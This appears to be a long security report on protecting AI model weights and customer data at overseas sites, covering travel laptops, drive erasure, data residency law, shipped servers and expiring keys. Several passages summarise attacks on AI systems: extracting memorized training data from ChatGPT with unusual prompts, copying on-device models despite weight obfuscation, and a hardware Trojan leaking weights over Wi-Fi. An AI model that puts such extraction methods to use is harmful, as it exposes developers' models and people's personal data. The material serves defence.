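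Examiners have to copy the firmware separately because it is stored on other chips. They compare its hash with the one recorded before the trip. Altered firmware can return a false copy of itself to software that tries to read it, so reading the chip directly with external equipment is more reliable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend periodic deep inspections of sensitive devices at ISL3 and above. These inspections cover firmware and settings, and sometimes involve taking the device apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers (devices that record typing).

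Few companies will do all this for every trip. A laptop that stayed with its holder the whole trip might get a ten-minute check of the case and the firmware hash, so that specialists have time to examine one that customs held for an hour.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

NIST has a separate guide to erasing storage, and its current revision became final in September 2025. NIST says the revision puts less weight on hands-on instructions and more on running an erasure programme across an organisation. The July draft, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), describes three methods: clear, purge and destroy. It treats cryptographic erasure as a kind of purging.

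| Method | How it works | What it prevents | Can the drive go back into use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location the user can reach, or restores factory settings | Simple recovery through the normal interface | Yes | Can miss hidden areas of the drive |
| Purge | Uses the drive's own commands to erase all of its storage | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | Usually | Relies on the manufacturer having built the commands correctly |
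| Cryptographic erasure | Destroys every copy of the encryption key | Laboratory recovery, as long as the encryption holds | Yes | A surviving key, or files saved before encryption was on |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the drive | Laboratory recovery | No | Partial damage leaves readable pieces |

Clearing is a poor choice for a laptop that has been in a high-risk region. Modern laptops use flash memory, which keeps spare space that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, where the user can reach only 900. Overwriting those 900 gigabytes could leave old data in the other 124, about 12% of the drive. Repeated overwriting doesn't solve this. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

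Cryptographic erasure suits travel laptops because the technicians turned on encryption before adding any files, which is one of the conditions for relying on it. The company also has to destroy any spare key that it keeps in case the employee forgets her password. Encryption software may also leave keys on the drive where other programs can find them. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise combining cryptographic erasure with a second method unless the organisation is confident that it has destroyed every key. (Developers can also use it to erase whole sites, which a later section covers.)

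Drives have to be destroyed thoroughly, because bending one or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because drives now store data so densely that a fragment can hold a lot of it. Strong magnets work on some older hard disks but can't be relied on to erase flash memory.

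Someone should then check that the wipe worked. Blancco, which sells erasure software, explains that the revised guide separates two checks. Verification confirms that the operation finished without errors, and validation confirms that the data are gone. The guide also recommends a certificate for each drive with its serial number and the method used. A company with hundreds of travel laptops needs these records to notice when one has not been returned.

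### Reissue or destroy

A perfect wipe of the drive may still leave a firmware implant in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that one computer can contain several kinds of storage, including a hard drive, a motherboard and read-only memory, which may each need a different wiping method. The purge command erases only the drive, so an implant on the motherboard survives, starts before the newly installed operating system and can infect it. An attacker who has altered the drive's own firmware could also make the drive report a successful purge without erasing anything.

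NIST's guide is meant to keep the next holder of a drive from reading the last holder's files, so following it doesn't make a tampered computer trustworthy. To remove a firmware implant, a technician has to identify the affected chip, then rewrite it from a trusted copy or replace the part.

Under the simplest rule, if the laptop never left the engineer's control and the firmware hash matches, technicians purge the drive, reinstall the software and return the laptop to the travel pool. They don't reissue it as an ordinary office machine, in case they missed something. If the laptop was out of her sight, they examine it and then destroy it, unless they find an implant, in which case they keep it as evidence.

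Destroying laptops after risky trips is affordable even for a company whose staff travel a lot. Suppose staff make 200 such trips a year, each with a $1,500 laptop. Destroying every laptop would cost $300,000 a year. If one in ten left its holder's control, destroying only those would cost $30,000. The examiners' time probably costs more than the hardware.

### Berkeley Lab, Beijing and Google

Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory in California, goes further than NIST's control. Its staff may not take government-owned laptops or tablets to any country on a Department of Energy risk list, even if they are only changing planes there. The rule also applies to private trips. Staff with a good reason can apply for an exception when they request permission to travel.

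The Lab says that foreign governments have become more likely to track or seize its devices, on both official and personal trips, and that other national laboratories have seen a similar rise. It gives no figures. For foreign travel in general, it offers loaner laptops and tells staff to log out of password managers, delete passwords saved in the browser and choose a unique Lab password, since someone may ask them for it on the trip. A ban on work devices may lead people to read their work email on their own phones, which an employer generally can't inspect or wipe.

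The American delegation that accompanied President Trump to Beijing in May 2026 used temporary devices throughout. IBTimes UK's *Trump Team Hit With 'Digital Blackout' During Tense China Showdown*, citing Fox News, reported that officials left their own phones and laptops behind and avoided hotel Wi-Fi, public charging points and services that copy files to the cloud. They held sensitive conversations in person. Executives from companies including Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and BlackRock followed the same rules. The American news site Townhall (2026) added that everyone, including reporters, received a temporary phone and that the government allowed only chargers and power banks it had checked.

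Accounts differ on what happened to the devices afterwards. IBTimes UK reported that they were checked for tampering. Townhall quoted Emily Goodin, a New York Post reporter on the trip, who wrote that staff collected the temporary phones, along with badges and pins from the Chinese hosts, and threw them in a bin at the foot of the aircraft's stairs. Both accounts may be true if staff kept some devices and discarded others. Throwing a phone away in Beijing keeps any implant off the plane, but it means the company can't inspect the phone later, and it leaves behind any data still stored on it. A company that wants to check its devices for tampering after a trip should bring them home in a sealed bag.

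These reports describe precautions and don't show that anyone attacked the delegation's phones. China denies improper surveillance of foreign officials.

Google automatically limited network access for employees in certain countries, according to the indictment of Linwei Ding. Such limits protect the company's servers if someone else gets hold of an employee's laptop. They don't protect files already on the laptop, so they can't replace a clean device.

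### Are country lists fair?

There is little public evidence for treating some countries differently. Berkeley Lab reports a rise but gives no numbers, and the Beijing delegation acted on an assumption. The burden falls unevenly, because staff with family in a listed country face the rule on every visit home. Some of them may hide their trips, as with limits on network access. A list can also make staff careless in unlisted places, even though thieves steal laptops in every large city.

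Better evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose one in 100 devices returning from a certain country carries an implant, and inspections detect half of the implants. The chance that 100 inspections find nothing is 0.995^100, or about 61%. A company could therefore inspect laptops for years, find nothing and still have a real problem. That is a reason for caution, but the company also can't honestly tell an employee that it knows her visit home is dangerous.

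When the evidence is this uncertain, the rule should burden staff as little as possible. Lending someone a laptop for three weeks burdens her far less than forbidding her to travel or to work. Much of the unfairness also disappears if the company lends clean devices for every foreign trip by people with sensitive access, whatever the destination, and uses the country list only to decide how closely to inspect the devices afterwards. Staff should be able to get a device within a day, without having to explain a family visit. Lending for every trip costs more because the company needs a larger pool of devices, but it also covers thefts and border searches in countries that aren't on the list.

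The objection is stronger against outright bans such as Berkeley Lab's. A laboratory that does government work may need such a ban, and Berkeley Lab's exceptions make its ban less strict. A commercial developer that can provide clean laptops has less reason to ban devices outright.

### What a clean laptop cannot protect

A developer can keep its weights on servers and off every laptop, but it can't do the same with what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They are valuable because better methods have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A stolen model is useful until a better one appears, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards,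 if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

Disk wipes and egress caps can't stop leaks through conversation, and some of the most important insights are small enough to leak that way. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

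Conversation is probably the greatest danger on a trip. In elicitation, an intelligence officer draws out information through friendly talk, and the target may never realise it. AI researchers are easy to approach this way because their field values open discussion and they may not know exactly which details their employer considers secret. It could happen at a conference dinner, or at a conference the intelligence service has organised for the purpose. Private conversations aren't safe either, since one commercial directional microphone has an effective range of 150 metres.

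People nearby can also read sensitive information off a device's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. An airport lounge is unlikely to be any safer than those offices. An inexpensive privacy filter helps by darkening the screen for anyone sitting to the side, but it doesn't block a camera directly behind the user.

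The RAND study's rankings are based more on the judgement of 20 experts than on measured frequencies. The experts agreed that insiders and human intelligence were the main risks, but disagreed about how much disruption was worth accepting. Specialists in ordinary cybersecurity were more sceptical of expensive physical protections than people with intelligence backgrounds.

The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At ISL4, staff with access to insights also need approval for foreign travel. At ISL5, the developer may forbid some trips and might require staff to live on site, conditions that few researchers would accept.

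Developers can more easily send staff who know little sensitive information to customers than to research conferences. A support engineer who can install the product but has never seen the training methods has little to reveal, whether under pressure or in casual conversation. For conferences, the people most worth sending usually know the most. The developer can agree with them beforehand which topics are off limits, and ask them to report anyone who keeps returning to those topics.

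## Training data, customer data and logs

A developer can protect some of its research secrets by choosing carefully whom it sends abroad, but it has less control over customer data because people in the region create more of it whenever they use the model. Sherman (2025) warns in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that policymakers tend to focus on one part of an AI system at a time, such as training data around 2017 and model weights now. A site that protects its weights can still lose customer data, such as a hospital's patient records.

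Sherman also finds that ordinary measures such as access controls, monitoring and encryption would reduce many of the risks to AI data. A developer has to know what data a site holds before it can apply them.

### What a regional site holds

The retention periods in this table are suggestions. A contract or local law may require longer ones.

| Data | Who wants them | Need to be in the region? | How long to keep them |
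|---|---|---|---|
| General training data | Competitors, and criminals looking for personal details | No | Not at all in the region |
| Fine-tuning examples | The customer's rivals, intelligence services | Only if the developer fine-tunes there | Until the new model passes its tests |
| Prompts and answers | Police, intelligence services, blackmailers | While the model is answering | From no time to a few days |
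| Retrieval database | The same people | Usually, if the model runs there | As long as the customer uses the documents |
| Safety logs | Security services, and people trying to evade the checks | Rarely | A few months |
| Crash dumps | Anyone looking for keys or passwords | Only until engineers have found the fault | Hours or days |
| Backups | Anyone who wants the originals | One copy, if the service must recover quickly | No longer than the originals |

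A retrieval database holds documents that software searches to find passages to add to a prompt. It often contains the most valuable data at the site, because the customer has gathered its important documents there and made them easy to search. The software should check each user's permissions before it searches. Otherwise a junior clerk could learn what is in the minister's correspondence by asking the model.

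Safety logs record requests that automatic checks flagged as possible misuse. In some countries, a list of people who asked about explosives or protests would be very useful to the police. A developer can run the checks in the region and send only the serious cases abroad for review, if the law and the customer allow it.

Crash dumps are easy to overlook. When a program crashes, the server may save a copy of the program's memory so that engineers can find the fault. That copy can contain customers' prompts, decryption keys and parts of the weights, all unencrypted. Engineers should turn dumps off on machines that hold weights, or encrypt the dumps so that they can be read only with a key the developer keeps outside the region.

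### Collecting less and limiting each theft

Data minimization means collecting and keeping only what a task requires. For example, a ministry might use a model to draft letters to benefit applicants. The model needs the reason for each decision but not the applicant's name or bank account number. Software on the ministry's computers can replace those details with codes before sending the prompt, then restore them in the finished letter. Anyone who steals the developer's logs would then get codes in place of the names and account numbers.

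Removing identifiers works less well when the text itself describes someone. A prompt about the only judge in a small town who has had a kidney transplant identifies her even without her name. Developers should treat logs of such prompts as sensitive even after software has removed the names.

If each customer's data is encrypted with a separate key, one stolen key can decrypt only one customer's data. The provider can also make a departing customer's data unreadable, including the backups, by destroying that customer's key. But separate keys offer little protection against an intruder who controls the service that requests them, so the key service should limit how many customers' keys one machine can obtain in an hour.

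Short retention periods limit how much old data an intruder can steal. A site that stores 1 gigabyte of prompts and answers a day holds 365 gigabytes if it keeps them for a year, but only 7 if it keeps them for a week. An intruder who stays undetected for a year can still copy each day's data before the site deletes it. Short retention also means that customers lose their old conversations and engineers have fewer examples to study when something goes wrong.

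Software at the edge of the site can inspect outgoing files for payment card numbers, identity numbers or fake customer records that the developer has planted. Planted records are useful because legitimate staff have little reason to send them anywhere. Inspection fails if a thief encrypts the file first, so the site should also block files that the software can't read, unless they are going to an approved destination. The machine that runs the software is also a target because it has access to everybody's data.

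A developer can also require a second person to approve bulk exports. If approval is needed only for exporting more than 1,000 records in a day, a thief who takes 900 a day can remove 100,000 records in 112 days without it. If approval is also needed for exporting more than 5,000 in a month, the thief will need it on the sixth day. The customer's staff will sometimes have to wait for approval too, for instance when they prepare an annual report.

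### A customer file and an egress cap

An egress cap that would delay a model thief for weeks does little to protect a customer file. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so at 10 Mbit/s the transfer takes:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A gigabyte of plain text is roughly half a million pages.

The developer would have to lower the cap to 5 kbit/s for the customer file to take 18.5 days to transfer, as long as the two-terabyte model. That is about a third of what the ministry with 5,000 employees needed for the model's answers alone, so the service would be unusable. For customer data, a developer has to rely instead on controls over who can read the records and how many they can export.

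### Training data inside the weights

A model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them word for word. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a bank's letters, the new weights may contain some of those letters. Deleting the training files doesn't remove the letters from the weights.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) measured how much memorized training data language models reveal. The researchers generated large amounts of text with several models and searched it for passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched known training data or a large collection of web text. Memorized passages usually made up less than 1% of the output from open models. ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal much less, but the researchers found an unusual kind of prompt that got around its training. With about $200 of requests,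 they extracted more than 10,000 different memorized passages. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details and found real ones, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in about 17%.

These rates come from older models, so they can't be used to predict how much of a customer's data a newer model would reveal. Fine-tuning could make the problem worse, because developers often train the model on the same small set of examples several times, and repetition encourages memorization. Someone who has stolen the weights can also search for memorized text indefinitely, without the developer filtering the answers or monitoring the search.

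The file that carries the data may be small, because developers often save the result of fine-tuning as an add-on to the original model. A 200-megabyte add-on takes less than three minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s. A thief also needs the original model to use the add-on, but anyone can download that model if its weights are open.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) found that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorized text about ten times less often. Removing names and account numbers before training prevents the model from memorizing them.

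RAND also lists differential privacy among its controls for model weights. This technique limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise to the changes, so it is hard to tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the training data. This usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss tends to be greatest with small datasets, which most customers have.

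For many customers, a retrieval database is safer than fine-tuning. The developer can delete a document from the database or hide it from particular users, but can't reliably do either with text the model has learned. Where fine-tuning is necessary, engineers can add invented sentences to the training data and later test whether the model repeats them. If it does, the model should stay under the same restrictions as the data.

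### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts deals that give countries of concern access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The department's *Data Security* page describes these restrictions as "effectively export controls". The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

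The rule also applies to "covered persons". These include foreign individuals who live mainly in those countries. They also include foreign companies that are based there, or that are at least half owned by those countries' governments or by other covered persons. A developer could therefore break the rule without sending any data to China, for example by letting a Chinese-owned contractor in Singapore read its logs.

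How much data counts as "bulk" depends on the type of data, according to the US Department of Justice's FAQ, *Data Security Program* (2025). The last column gives examples from AI services.

| Type of data | Number of Americans | Where an AI service might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 | A medical research database |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 | Voice or face recognition |
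| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Logs from a phone app |
| Health data | 10,000 | Conversations about illness |
| Financial data | 10,000 | Uploaded bank statements |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 | Customer accounts |

The rule bans selling or licensing bulk data to covered persons. It also bans deals that give them access to bulk genomic data. It allows employment, supplier and investment agreements that give them access to other kinds of bulk data only if the American company follows security requirements set by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. These include minimizing, masking or encrypting the data.

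Deleting logs doesn't reset the count, because the thresholds cover all dealings with the same foreign party over the previous 12 months. Suppose a contractor in Hong Kong helps maintain a health chatbot and can read the conversations of 1,000 new American patients each month. Even if the developer deletes the logs every 30 days, the contractor will have had access to 10,000 people's data after ten months, enough to count as bulk. Anonymized and encrypted data also count.

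A model that memorizes its training data can itself fall under the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* (2025) gives the example of an American subsidiary whose parent company is from China or another country of concern. The subsidiary trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells access worldwide, including to its parent, although it knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce the data. This is a prohibited transaction even though the subsidiary never sold the data itself. A developer that trains on such records should therefore test for memorization before offering the model to covered persons.

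The civil penalty can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule*. Wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. Lawyers have begun to cite the rule in private class actions, although it doesn't give individuals a right to sue.

A country of concern may require a company to store data locally. This can conflict with US rules if the company uses a local cloud provider, because that provider is a covered person. Suppose the data include health records of 10,000 Americans living in the country. The company may be able to satisfy both governments by encrypting the records, storing them there and keeping the keys abroad, so that the provider can't read them.

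That arrangement may fail if the company is ordered to produce readable records. The company must then choose between refusing, which could endanger its local staff, and handing over data that the American rule was meant to protect. The rule covers commercial agreements, so it doesn't clearly settle what a company should do when police present such an order. The surest protection is to have no such records in the country, which may mean not offering the service there.

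In most high-risk regions, the host is not a covered person. A developer with a site in Brazil, for example, mainly has to check whether any supplier or employee with access is a covered person, and forbid foreign buyers of bulk data from reselling the data to covered persons.

### Tesla's driving data in China

Tesla trains its driver-assistance software on video from customers' cars. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that China didn't allow the company to send training video abroad and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Fortune, 2025). The video was therefore in a different country from Tesla's main training computers. As a partial substitute, the company used publicly available online videos of Chinese streets.

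Tesla has since moved the training to China, where the data is. It completed a data centre in Shanghai in 2021 and now keeps all the data in China, according to the Global Times' *Reports of Tesla shutting down Shanghai data center 'false'*, which relays another Chinese newspaper's report. A training centre in Shanghai's Lingang district opened in February 2026. It is unclear how Tesla got past the American restriction that Musk described. The Global Times is a state-run paper, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*, also reports Tesla's statement that the Shanghai data centre was "operating normally" in August.

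On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced that it was extending its assisted driving in China from highways to city streets. Approval for the full system was still pending, according to The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*. The delay had several causes, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell how much the data rules contributed.

A data residency law can affect where a developer keeps its model as well as its data. If training video can't leave a country, the developer has to bring a copy of the model's weights into that country to train on the video. The developer should also check whether the law allows the trained weights to leave, since they may contain some of the data.

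### Saudi storage rules and data embassies

Saudi Arabia is considering a policy that would require companies to store personal data in the country, but it is also considering one that would let foreign governments keep data there under their own laws.

The storage requirement is part of draft changes to the Saudi data protection regulations, published on 6 October 2026. According to Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026), the current rules contain no such general requirement. Companies could still transfer data abroad if they followed the existing transfer rules. The consultation closed on 5 November, and the changes would take effect 60 days after official publication.

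The National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* notes that the draft doesn't explain how the requirement would apply to backups or to cloud services that spread data across several countries. Gowling WLG's *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI services. A prompt typed in Riyadh might pass through a gateway in Bahrain to a model in Ireland and be logged in Virginia, and each system may store it for a different length of time. If the law requires only that a copy be kept in the Kingdom, the developer has one more copy to protect, but if the sole copy must be there, the developer may have to run the model there too.

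A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under another country's laws. According to Reed Smith, Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement to keep a safe copy of government data abroad. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would extend the idea to AI data centres. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types of hub, ranging from one that the guest country would operate alone, with full autonomy, to hybrids in which Saudi courts could assist foreign ones.

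The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. It was still a draft in January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). DGA Group's July survey of new Saudi rules on AI and data, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), doesn't list it. A developer therefore shouldn't assume this protection exists when planning a site.

Supporters argue that such a law would reassure foreign companies and spare them from complying with several countries' data rules at once. The draft would forbid the Saudi state from intruding. In Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, Stephen Beard of the property firm Knight Frank called the draft "optically a fantastic move" but also asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" The government could later withdraw or ignore the immunity it grants a site, and a foreign developer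 would have little chance of stopping officials who were already in the building.

The protection also depends on an agreement between the two governments, so a developer can't obtain it alone. EnterpriseAM reported that the draft would give a guest country 120 days to retrieve its data if the agreement ended. This is enough time for an orderly departure but may not help if relations collapse suddenly. An embassy's data therefore need the same encryption as any other data in a host's building, with the keys kept in the guest country. Encryption would also protect the data from a break-in that the Saudi government hadn't approved.

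### Deleting logs and still detecting theft

Short log retention makes it harder to investigate a theft that staff discover late. If a site deletes all its logs after 30 days and staff notice an intruder 90 days after the break-in, they can't see how the intruder got in or what was taken during the first two months. They may have to tell every customer to assume their data was stolen.

A developer can largely resolve this by storing what people wrote separately from records of who accessed which files. An access record contains the account, the time, the file and the number of bytes sent, but not the text. The developer might delete prompts within a week and keep access records for two years. At 200 bytes each, a million access records a day take up only 200 megabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year.

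The site should continuously send its access logs abroad, to storage where nobody in the region can change or delete them. Otherwise an intruder with an administrator's account can erase evidence of the intrusion. A day's logs take less than three minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s.

American law gives companies another reason to keep logs. Mondaq's *The DOJ Bulk Data Security Program*, an opinion article, argues that investigators may ask a company to prove who could have reached a dataset 18 months earlier, including people who never opened it. Access records alone aren't enough to prove this, because they show only what people did. The company also needs dated copies of its permission lists and of any exceptions it granted. The article may overstate how often such inquiries will happen, but permission lists are easy to save and contain no customer's text.

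Some abuse is visible only in the text. To detect distillation, for example, a developer may need to compare thousands of prompts from accounts that seem unrelated. If it has promised to keep no prompts, it has to run these checks as requests arrive and save only the results, such as a score for each account. It will miss patterns that nobody thought to look for at the time. Keeping a small random sample would help, but would break the promise unless the customer agreed to it beforehand.

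Access records are also sensitive. Anyone who obtains them can learn that a particular official used the model at three in the morning, or that a ministry tripled its use before an announcement. The developer can replace names with codes and store the list matching codes to names outside the region. A strict data residency law may require both the records and the list to stay in the region, in which case the developer should at least store them in separate systems with different administrators.

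## Shipped equipment and sites that are seized, damaged or abandoned

Access logs and permission lists are useful while a developer knows where its machines are and who has physical access to them. After a courier loses a server or an army takes over a building, the developer may not know either, and it may be too late to reach the equipment. Most of the protection therefore has to be in place before the equipment ships.

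### Shipping a server without the model

Suppose a developer supplies a bank with a server that will run a model in the bank's own building. The server leaves the factory without weights, customer data or passwords, so a thief who takes it from a customs warehouse gets only hardware. The developer sends the weights later, over the network or on an encrypted disk shipped separately. Sending a two-terabyte model over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes just under two days.

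OpenAI also delivered model weights separately from the machine when it supplied an American national laboratory. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that its Venado supercomputer was running the o3 model after moving to a classified network. According to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal cases, with armed security officers. A commercial developer can get much of the same protection for less money by encrypting the disk and sending the key by another route.

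Someone the developer trusts should inspect the server before connecting it. The inspector should compare the serial numbers and seals with the factory's records, look for parts that aren't in the factory's photographs, and check the firmware against its recorded hash. Thiergart and colleagues also call for tests for counterfeit parts and lists of approved manufacturers. Approving manufacturers matters because an inspection is unlikely to reveal a change inside a chip.

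The developer's key service releases the key to the weights only after a server has passed attestation, and it locks the key to that server. A server that goes missing in transit therefore never receives a key.

While the server is in use, tamper sensors can detect an opened case or a drilled panel and erase the keys almost immediately. A small battery keeps the sensors working if someone unplugs the server. A determined host may still get past them. Sensors also raise false alarms. If each of 1,000 machines has one every five years, the developer has to deal with about four a week. A sensor should therefore erase only the keys, which the developer can replace after an inspection, and leave the machine undamaged.

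When the contract ends, the developer stops issuing keys and the customer returns the server in sealed, tracked packaging. Staff check every drive against the original list before erasing or shredding it, and treat a missing drive as stolen. A broken drive that can't carry out an erase command may still be readable in a laboratory, so the contract should forbid repair companies from keeping faulty parts.

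### Vehicles, robots and drones

Unlike a server, which usually stays in a locked room, a delivery robot or drone works among strangers and may never come back. The model it carries is normally far smaller than a frontier model because it has to run on battery power, and it also has to keep working when the connection fails.

The developer can load a key shortly before each journey and make it expire soon afterwards. For a 40-minute drone flight, a key that lasts two hours allows for delays. If the drone comes down in the wrong place, whoever finds it has a usable key for less than two hours.

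A key-based lock must not shut down a machine when a sudden stop would be dangerous. A car that lost its driving software on a motorway could kill someone, so the lock should take effect only after the car has parked. The delay gives a thief a little more time, but that risk is much smaller.

### Extracting models from devices people own

Phones show what can happen when someone has unlimited time with a device. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study that found many apps leave their models unprotected. Other apps encrypt only the stored file, which doesn't protect the model while the app is running.

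*SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone-based AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes research tools that find unprotected models inside apps and others that copy decrypted models from memory. An attacker can use these tools on their own phone, without going near a victim. Theft is still "far from trivial", according to the survey, because some developers use their own encryption methods and unusual software. That may discourage a rival app maker, but an intelligence service with a captured drone probably has the resources for the extra work.

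A captured model can also endanger devices still in use, because an attacker can study it to find inputs that fool it. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers identified the public models that phone apps were based on and used similar models to prepare misleading inputs. The attack worked on 38 of 53 apps. If someone captures one delivery robot, its developer should therefore consider updating the model in all the others.

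Some devices disguise the weights because their graphics chips can't protect them. A small protected processor alters the weights, passes them to the graphics chip for the heavy multiplication, and corrects the result, so the graphics chip never has the true weights. For example, the processor might multiply one column of weights by seven and later divide the corresponding results by seven.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness shared by several published schemes that disguise the weights of a model stored on a device. The device's owner could record the disguised weights and use them to build a close copy of the model, with the help of the public model the developer had started from and a little training data, typically less than 1% of the original amount. The tests covered four models, the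 largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

Zhou and colleagues also designed a stronger disguise. On average, it reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without seeing any weights. But they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it would resist a new one.

These results matter most to companies that fine-tune an open model for their own devices. A frontier model trained from scratch has no public starting model to compare it with, so the same attack wouldn't work without changes. The study also excluded GPUs with confidential computing.

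### Weights hidden in Wi-Fi traffic

A device can also leak its model without being captured if someone altered its chip during design or manufacture, a change known as a hardware Trojan. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo et al., October 2025) demonstrates one that hides weights in a device's normal Wi-Fi transmissions. The thief needs a receiver within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30–50 metres indoors.

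| Model | What it does | Size | Time to leak once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, compact version | Reads handwritten digits | 61 kilobytes | 20 seconds |
| LeNet-5 | Reads handwritten digits | 247 kilobytes | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Detects objects in pictures | 10.5 megabytes | 56 minutes |
| Gesture model trained on IBM data | Recognises hand and arm movements | 17 megabytes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
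| MobileNetV3-Large | Classifies photographs | 21.9 megabytes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

With a strong signal, one pass was enough for every stolen model to match the original's accuracy. With a weak signal, transmission errors sharply reduced the accuracy of all but the compact LeNet-5. The researchers could correct these errors by receiving the weights nine times and taking the most common value of each bit, which would take almost 18 hours for the largest model.

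The hidden channel carried about 3,100 bytes per second. At that rate, a two-gigabyte model in a robot would take about a week to leak, and a two-terabyte frontier model would take about 20 years. The Trojan is therefore a much greater threat to small devices that stay in one place for a long time than to data centres.

The prototype had no AI accelerator, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the radio can transmit the weights, but not that a Trojan can collect them from a working AI chip. Barbaza and colleagues also assumed that the thief already knew the model's architecture.

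A buyer is unlikely to find such a Trojan. On the test chip, the Trojan raised the share of logic in use only from 31% to 32%, and taking a chip apart to look for one destroys the chip. Software trained to recognise hidden channels can detect known types but may miss a new one. Buying equipment without a radio avoids the problem. If a device needs a radio, putting it on a separate chip from a different supplier should make this attack harder, because the Trojan needs a path from the weights to the transmitter.

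### Three ways to disable lost equipment

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote wipe command | A device that is switched on and connected | The thief keeps the device offline | The developer reloads the keys or data |
| Key that expires unless renewed | A clock that the thief can't turn back | The decrypted weights are still in memory | The customer waits for a new key |
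| Physical destruction | Staff on site, or a mechanism built into the device | Staff run out of time, or leave readable pieces | The hardware is gone |

An expiring key is the best main defence because it still expires if a thief cuts the connection. A remote wipe is still worth sending, since it takes little effort and some thieves carelessly leave the device connected. Physical destruction works without a network but is hard to automate safely. A device that burned itself could injure bystanders, and few carriers would accept it as cargo. Destroying only the chip that holds the keys is more practical.

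The developer also has to notice the loss. If a stolen server stays connected, the key service will keep renewing its key until somebody reports the theft or an alarm goes off. Staff should therefore investigate when a machine changes its network address or a customer stops sending requests.

### How long the key should last

A short key life limits how long a thief can use a stolen server, but it also cuts off legitimate customers when their connection fails. If a server must renew its key every hour to keep running and the network goes down for 24 hours, the server will stop within the first hour and stay down until the connection returns.

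| Key life | Honest customer's system is down for | Thief can use a disconnected server for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 18–19 hours | Up to 6 hours |
| 25 hours | No time | Up to 25 hours |
| 72 hours | No time | Up to 72 hours |

The 6-hour key has between five and six hours left when the network fails, depending on when the server last renewed it. The longest outage that a customer can be sure of surviving is therefore:

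guaranteed outage = key life − time between renewals

A 25-hour key renewed every hour has at least 24 hours left if renewals stop. If the server renewed it every 12 hours, the customer would be guaranteed only 13 hours, while a thief could still have up to 25. More frequent renewal guarantees the customer more time without increasing the maximum a thief could have.

How long a key should last depends on what happens when the model stops. A bank that uses the model to summarise documents can wait until the next day, so six hours may be enough. A hospital that depends on it may need 72 hours, and the developer can compensate for the longer exposure by putting a less valuable model there. Alternatively, the developer could give the frontier model a six-hour key and have an open-weight model take over when the key expires.

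A second connection also helps. A renewal message is only a few kilobytes, so a slow satellite link can carry it when the main cable is down. In a war, the other side may jam the satellite signal too, and the customer then has only until the key expires.

### Keys and weights still in memory

An expired key may not stop a model that is already running, because the key and the decrypted weights may remain in memory. Unless the software erases them when the key expires, the model could run for months on a server that nobody switches off. A host could try to prevent the erasure or turn back the clock. The software that checks the expiry time should therefore run inside the area protected by confidential computing and use a counter that the host can't change.

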